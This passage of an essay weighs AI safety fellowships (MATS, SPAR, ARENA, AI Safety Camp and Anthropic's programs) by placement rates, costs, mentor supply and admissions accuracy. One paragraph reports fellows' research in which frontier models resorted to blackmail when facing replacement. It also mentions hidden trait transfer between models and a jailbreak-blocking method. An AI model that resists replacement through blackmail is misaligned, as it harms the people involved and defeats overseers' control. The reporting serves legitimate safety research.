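Arb looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had no earlier publications on AI or AI safety and at least one afterward, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Arb then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, since they might well have entered AI safety anyway. That left eight people (7.9% of the 101) whose careers had plausibly changed direction. Holton estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

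Arb surveyed all past participants in the camp, but only 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four called the camp pivotal, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who did not reply, it was pivotal for 4 of 249 participants, or 1.6%.

The organisers had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. At a rate of 5–10%, the camp would add five to ten researchers a year at $6,000 to $60,000 each, with $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range. For comparison, Arb found that Long-Term Future Fund grants for retraining came to about $53,000 a year. The camp looks cheap partly because participants work for free. At ten hours a week for three months, 100 people put in about 13,000 hours, or 1,300 to 2,600 hours for each researcher added. The dollar figure leaves out this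 time, though most participants presumably get something out of it.

The 8% figure also has problems. Publications miss engineers and policy staff, and Arb's filter excludes machine-learning researchers who switch to safety, who may be the kind of people the field most wants to add. Still, Holton had expected to find almost no real changes of direction and was surprised by how many there were.

ARENA's surveys are limited evidence about placement, because participants fill them in on the last day. Six of the 26 people who finished in June 2026 had full-time safety jobs lined up, but, as ARENA acknowledges, all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes. ARENA calls two of these "counterfactual placements" because they came about through being at ARENA, although neither had yet led to a job. In the round before, ARENA credited itself with one hiring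 process among 29 participants, for a total of three among 55 people over the two rounds. That number will probably rise, since 13 of the June group were applying for safety jobs or planned to, but only a later follow-up could show by how much.

Even less is known about where SPAR's mentees go. SPAR says that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints and that some mentees have received full-time job offers. Kairos, which runs SPAR, found around 80 former participants from across all its programs in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for former participants, and staff then checked each result by hand against a fairly strict list of safety organisations. Kairos believes it was the main route into the field for a very large fraction of these people, partly because many had no contact with any other program. It gives neither that fraction nor the number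 of people it searched for, so we cannot calculate a placement rate or a cost per added researcher.

Nobody seems to have estimated the cost per added researcher for MATS either. MATS gave each summer 2026 fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, so a place cost at least $27,000 before housing, staff and any extension. If one fellow in ten would otherwise never have entered the field, the cost per added researcher is at least $270,000, or at least $54,000 if half would not have. The first figure is far higher than AI Safety Camp's, and the second is close to the top of Arb's range. MATS might still be worth the higher price because it aims to produce research leaders, but this is very uncertain.

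Clay says that several people who lead fellowships strongly want a measure of counterfactual effect. A natural way to measure this is to track applicants who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be similar in ability and motivation. Large programs already have the application records. Until one does this, premise 2 has decent support for the early stages, where perhaps one participant in ten or twenty becomes a researcher who otherwise would not have, but little direct support for the expensive fellowships.

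### Fellowships run by frontier labs

Placement rates also don't measure whether the jobs make AI safer. In a comment, Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in the dataset, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. This estimate is as rough as the 80% figure. MATS listed three alumni who had described their 2024 jobs as capabilities work. One was on Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third worked on startups meant to boost AI safety, which hardly fits the description of capabilities work.

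Many more fellows go to the labs to work on safety, and Anthropic's own program is the most direct route. Anthropic says that over 65% of its 200-plus fellows have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. In an earlier job advertisement, Anthropic said that over 40% of previous fellows had received a full-time offer, but that it did not guarantee offers. The 35% and 40% figures are compatible, since some people turn offers down and the cohorts may differ.

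These are high rates for a four-month program. But the fellowship also works as a long job trial, and Anthropic would surely have hired some of the 35% without it. The figure is therefore good evidence that the program is a way into Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it increases the number of safety researchers.

Much of what the fellows produce is useful outside Anthropic. In one project, they put 16 frontier models in simulated companies and found that models from several labs resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. In another, they showed that a model can pass on a trait, such as a liking for owls, to another model through sequences of numbers unrelated to owls. Other work serves Anthropic's products more directly. One fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)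 from only a few examples, and it became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's released models.

Anthropic's newer *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post goes further in that direction. It lasts four months, pays $100,000 to $167,000, and is for people with doctorates or similar experience in philosophy, law, economics, policy or cognitive science. Fellows design evaluations and reinforcement-learning tasks to improve Claude's reasoning in their field. Anthropic hopes this will help with hard questions, including AI safety itself, but making a model better at law or economics is capabilities work by any ordinary definition.

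Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI also mentor fellows through independent programs such as MATS.

### Whether supplying the labs does harm

Some critics object even to safety jobs at AI labs. In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that AI safety would be no further behind if everyone doing applied safety work at the labs had never worked there. His evidence was Kimi K2, a Chinese model that seemed about as well aligned as Anthropic's. On this view, lab safety researchers have at most produced evidence that alignment is hard, and they lend respectability to a race they should be warning people about, because working at a lab has put many of them under pressure to understate the difficulty and the danger.

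Kidd agreed that it is bad for the world when AI companies double or triple in size every year, but thought it would be worse if safety researchers failed to keep up. According to Kidd's post, the number of working safety researchers grows by only about 25% a year. At that rate, the field would roughly double in three years, while a company that doubles annually would grow eightfold. Kidd wants more safety staff at every stage, at both Anthropic and Kimi's developer, to reduce the "alignment tax", the extra effort and expense of building a system safely. Even a reckless company may adopt safety measures if they add little to its work and spending.

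Habryka's comparison with Kimi K2 seems weaker than it looks, because labs publish much of their safety research and other developers can copy it. Two models may therefore behave similarly well because of the work Habryka dismisses. The point about pressure is harder to answer. Someone with a large salary and shares in a lab has an obvious reason to believe that the lab is doing well, and no placement survey would show this.

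A commenter on Kairos's funding announcement raised a different worry, that safety work lets the labs go faster. If progress requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and plenty of people want the capabilities jobs, each new safety researcher allows a lab to hire nine more capabilities researchers. Someone who runs a university group replied that safety is so neglected that it would be worth accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher. In a field of 900 capabilities and 100 safety researchers, adding 100 of each would raise the safety share from 10% to about 17%.

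Which of them is right depends on whether a shortage of safety work holds the labs back. It sometimes does, because a lab that can't stop jailbreaks may have to delay a model, and the fellow's method at Anthropic helped stop them. But if the labs always needed safety researchers in proportion to their size, they could hardly have doubled or tripled each year while the supply of researchers grew by a quarter. Most of their growth therefore probably doesn't depend on these programs, so the commenter's worry is less serious than the one about pressure.

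Both objections also apply to only part of the programs' work. Clay's rough data suggest that most fellows who stay in AI safety work for nonprofits, so someone who objects only to lab jobs could still approve of most placements. That objection matters far more for Anthropic's program, because more than a third of its past fellows have joined the company.

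## Whether mentors, jobs and selection can keep up

Premise 3 is that there are enough mentors and jobs to absorb the people the programs train. For the winter 2024–25 program at MATS, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS had 80 places. For summer 2025 it had 115 mentor applicants, and Kidd says in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the number of mentor applications grows by about half each year.

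### Which mentors MATS accepts

MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. Its size therefore depends on how many mentors it approves and how many fellows it can pay and house, rather than on how many researchers volunteer to mentor.

MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they ask outside advisors to judge the people who apply to be mentors. For winter 2024–25 they listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and recruited 12, from labs, research nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers. The advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own areas, and all but one applicant got at least three ratings. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, and added some who averaged 5 to 7 to keep the research varied. MATS uses the term "chain of trust" for this process, in which advisors help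 select the mentors and the mentors then choose the fellows.

In practice the advisors judge research topics as well as supervisors. Seven of the 24 applicants in interpretability got in, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a commenter whom Kidd calls Jeremy complained that MATS had removed nearly all the mentors working on the real problems in technical alignment. Kidd replied that the complaint referred to two mentors, that both did important research, and that MATS had relied on its selection committee and feedback from past fellows. Jeremy praised how well MATS was run, but did not think that deferring to a committee excused its research priorities. Different advisors might well have approved different mentors.

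MATS also chose its cut-offs partly to fill 80 places, so some people it turned down may have been good enough. But it had few approved mentors to spare. Several mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and MATS filled only 77 places even after going to its waiting list.

Programs have tried several ways to get more from each mentor's time. One is to hire research managers. In the winter 2023–24 program, the median fellow told MATS that research management had helped them get 10% more done, which is useful but doesn't replace a mentor. Another is to give each mentor more fellows. The median fellow in winter 2024–25 shared a mentor with two others, compared with one other the summer before. Fellows on a joint project can help each other, but if they have separate projects, each gets less of the mentor's attention.

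Part-time remote programs expand most easily because they need no offices or stipends. As of late 2025, SPAR's latest round had about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that SPAR participants' research has much less impact on average. But SPAR also selects less strictly, so a difference in impact would not show that remote mentoring works badly.

### More junior researchers than junior jobs

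The shortage of senior people matters more once fellows look for work. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and few of the interviews covered governance.

Interviewees said that many talented juniors were arriving but organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with money to hire therefore looked for people who could work on their own and contribute immediately. Some larger organisations instead had room for more staff, but internal limits on headcount restricted hiring.

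This is compatible with the surplus of would-be mentors, because a researcher could sensibly want to mentor fellows but not hire junior employees. Mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than employing someone. A MATS mentor spends a little time each week for a few months, and MATS pays the fellow. An employer has to pay a salary and supervise the person indefinitely, and a bad choice is harder to undo.

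MATS uses three labels for the people these organisations want:

- Iterators run experiments and develop ideas quickly within an existing research agenda.
- Connectors create new research agendas.
- Amplifiers manage or support other people's research, for example by coordinating projects between organisations.

Technical organisations mostly wanted Iterators at the time of the interviews, and Kidd says MATS mainly places its fellows in those roles. But a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing.

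Interviewees had seen AI help experienced engineers more than juniors. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is poorly designed and correct it, while juniors tend to accept it until the code is so tangled that someone has to rewrite it. A senior engineer with AI agents can therefore do much of what a junior used to do, and interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well its 2024 report on the same subject had held up, so we do not know how accurate such forecasts are.

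If this one is right, fellows will need research taste sooner than Nanda's method teaches it.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only about four (6%) were open to beginners, meaning that the title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow" or the description asked for at most two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Anthropic's listings, which the site counts separately because most are not safety jobs, had a similar share of jobs open to beginners.

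Nearly half of the 69 titles were neither clearly junior nor clearly senior, so some of those jobs may have been within a fellow's reach. Only 11 openings stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median was four years. The count also leaves out unadvertised jobs and any organisation without a public feed. Still, if the four beginners' posts were replaced every two months, the eight organisations would advertise about 24 such posts a year, while research fellowships expected to take more than 2,000 people in 2026.

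The placement rates of around 80% for late-stage fellowships suggest that many fellows get jobs that do not look junior or are never publicly advertised. The shortage is therefore probably worst for people who have done only a short course or a part-time fellowship.

### Generalists and experienced recruits

One response is to train people for jobs that organisations struggle to fill. Kairos and Constellation set up the Generator Residency for generalists after hearing that research openings attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often had five or fewer qualified applicants, even when hundreds applied. The first round, from June to August 2026, was for 15 to 30 people. Residents were to spend a few weeks developing project ideas and meeting people at Constellation, then carry out a project with its own budget. The organisers hoped to place most of those looking for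 work within 12 months, so it is too early to say whether they succeeded.

The Residency has already produced new programs. Larkin lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy. Two residents also organised Praxis, which picked champion debaters from competition results and invited them to two days of talks on AI safety.

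*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends Praxis as a model for recruiting mid-career professionals. Someone with an established career has little reason to give up a good salary for a three-month fellowship with no job at the end. The essay proposes a short workshop, then a grant to pay for the move, then help finding a co-founder or a job. It suggests that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could teach these professionals enough about AI safety.

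A commenter doubted this, arguing that the cost of changing careers helps select for committed people, though it also excludes some who have families. The proposal seems more convincing for communications or operations, where recruits already have most of the skills they need, than for research.

In November 2026, Anthropic took applications for a Residency aimed at professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and staff-level engineers. It does not require a machine learning background. Placements last from six weeks to six months and pay at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, roughly 1.75 to 2.5 times what Anthropic's fellows get. Anthropic's reasoning, which resembles what MATS heard in its interviews, is that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more as models improve, and that senior people in other quantitative fields often have this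 ability.

Residents each have a mentor at Anthropic and start on problems its researchers have outlined, so the program takes up senior researchers' time at first. But a professor who stays in the field could probably supervise others much sooner than a new graduate, which would ease the shortage of supervisors.

### Whether this is credential inflation

Credential inflation occurs when employers ask for more qualifications for the same work because more applicants have them. In AI safety, newcomers would have to complete more programs to get the same job, without becoming any better at it.

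MATS has become harder to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who finished every stage of the application). For summer 2026, it made about 120 offers from roughly 2,200 applicants, a rate of 5.5% (MATS, 2026). Larkin, using Mikhail's roadmap, puts acceptance rates at 3–10% for selective full-time programs, about 20% for part-time remote ones and 1.6% for Anthropic's fellowship. These rates make the competition look worse than it is, because many people apply to several programs. Someone with an independent 5% chance at each of ten programs would have a 40% chance of getting into at least one, although the real chances are not independent.

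Employers also have a strong reason to prefer former fellows. The employers MATS interviewed trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a strong reference from a colleague they knew, more than interviews, degrees or even publications. They learned little from ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship is close to a requirement for outsiders because it is one of the few ways they can get a reference these employers trust. References from AI safety organisations also helped applicants get into MATS more than other references did, so people who already have connections in the field can more easily make new ones.

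Credential inflation is only part of the explanation. A mentor who has watched someone work for three months knows a lot about them, and employers are right to use that knowledge. If AI is making the remaining work harder, employers also have good reason to ask more of applicants. Credential inflation is a better explanation when people do one fellowship mainly to get into another, as Mikhail's advice implies, although Clay's data suggest that this was not yet the normal route.

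Some of MATS's interviewees suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Others wanted four-week work trials, which could test four to five times as many people but would produce less research. Yet organisations said that even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A standard evaluation would avoid the trade-offs of shorter trials and take very little effort.

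### How well MATS can predict who will do well

Premise 4 is that the programs can pick the right people. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to screen applicants and then grade those who passed. In the track for experimental work, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical ability for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant.

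Suppose a physicist scores 8 out of 10 for research and 7 for everything else. The total is 7.5 if MATS considers the research directly relevant, but 5.9 if MATS considers it distant. This difference could count heavily against the kind of experienced outsider Anthropic's Residency is meant to attract. The top-scoring applicants, about 600 people, then applied to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them.

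The best evidence on whether such methods work is MATS's unsigned analysis of its own admissions, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (10 May 2026). It covers a commercial coding test that applicants took in three cohorts, from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026. When one person who passed MATS's bar was compared with one who did not, the person who passed had the higher coding score 70–78% of the time (50% would be chance). But among fellows, the correlations between coding scores and mentors' later ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. With only 57 to 71 fellows in each cohort, none of these is clearly different from zero.

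Coding ability may still be useful, because mentors rated only the people who got in. Suppose the coding score had a correlation of 0.5 with research performance among all applicants, and MATS took the top 5% on the test. The people admitted would have similar scores, so if scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the correlation among them would be only about 0.21.

MATS also selects for other qualities, which can reduce the correlation further. A fellow who got in with a low coding score probably had something else in their favor, such as excellent papers, while one with a high score may have needed less. In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS acknowledges a similar problem and says the correlations would probably be higher across all applicants.

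The rest of the application predicts mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that application data explained less than a quarter of the variation in these ratings, but its figures for the three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%. Each figure comes from 55 to 67 fellows, and a model with several predictors can fit such a small group partly by luck. The ratings are also crude, because mentors who gave a fellow a high mark for one of the four qualities tended to do so for all of them.

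Researchers in other fields have found the same thing. *A Critical Disconnect*, by Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues, found that the factors five emergency medicine programs used to select residents did not correlate with how the residents performed as interns. That study has the same limitation, since it covers only doctors who got in.

MATS can probably identify applicants who are clearly not ready. Streams almost never ranked those with the lowest scores in the final stage, although that shows only that the scores agreed with the mentors' choices. According to the analysis, finely ranking strong applicants is largely guesswork, so MATS probably rejects many people who would have done about as well as those it accepts. The analysis recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, but MATS still used one for winter 2027.

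### Whether fellows are getting better or worse

In November 2025, Kidd wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka replied that the median participant had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. According to Habryka, about half of fellows finished the program unable to explain why AI might threaten human survival.

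Kidd called the claim about half of fellows incorrect and pointed to rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores, and to a falling acceptance rate. The May 2026 analysis weakens this reply. Coding scores did not predict mentors' ratings, and the ratings were roughly flat from summer 2024 to winter 2026, averaging 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10. Ratings may have risen before then, or mentors may have come to expect more. Habryka pointed out that a falling acceptance rate also fits the opposite view, since a more prestigious program attracts more people who are good at getting in.

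Habryka's evidence was mostly personal impressions. A fellow from both the fourth and eighth cohorts gave a more mixed account. They thought quality had fallen slightly. They had met some people in the eighth cohort who weren't particularly concerned about existential risk, but believed most were very concerned. By their account, the fourth cohort had more people who stood out, but also more who were very incompetent. If a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, a cohort with a higher average could still achieve less.

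Kidd and Habryka were largely judging fellows by different standards. Kidd looked at their ability to carry out research, which Kidd said a growing number of MATS mentors care about most. Habryka looked at whether they were concerned about the risk and understood it, and put little value on extra machine-learning skill. Later cohorts could therefore have been better by Kidd's standard and worse by Habryka's. Another commenter suggested this could have an innocent explanation, since people with a long-standing interest in AI safety had mostly applied to the early cohorts, and later, larger ones had to recruit from elsewhere.

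The admissions data offer slight support for Habryka's worry. In all three cohorts, mentors tended to rate fellows with higher coding scores lower on commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. But selection alone could produce this pattern if MATS accepts weaker coders only when they are unusually committed.

Execution matters more than understanding the risk for finishing a project, but less for what someone chooses to do afterward. A commenter who had helped with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety nonprofit, said the clearest change they had caused was in a participant who at first seemed uninterested in AI safety. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI.
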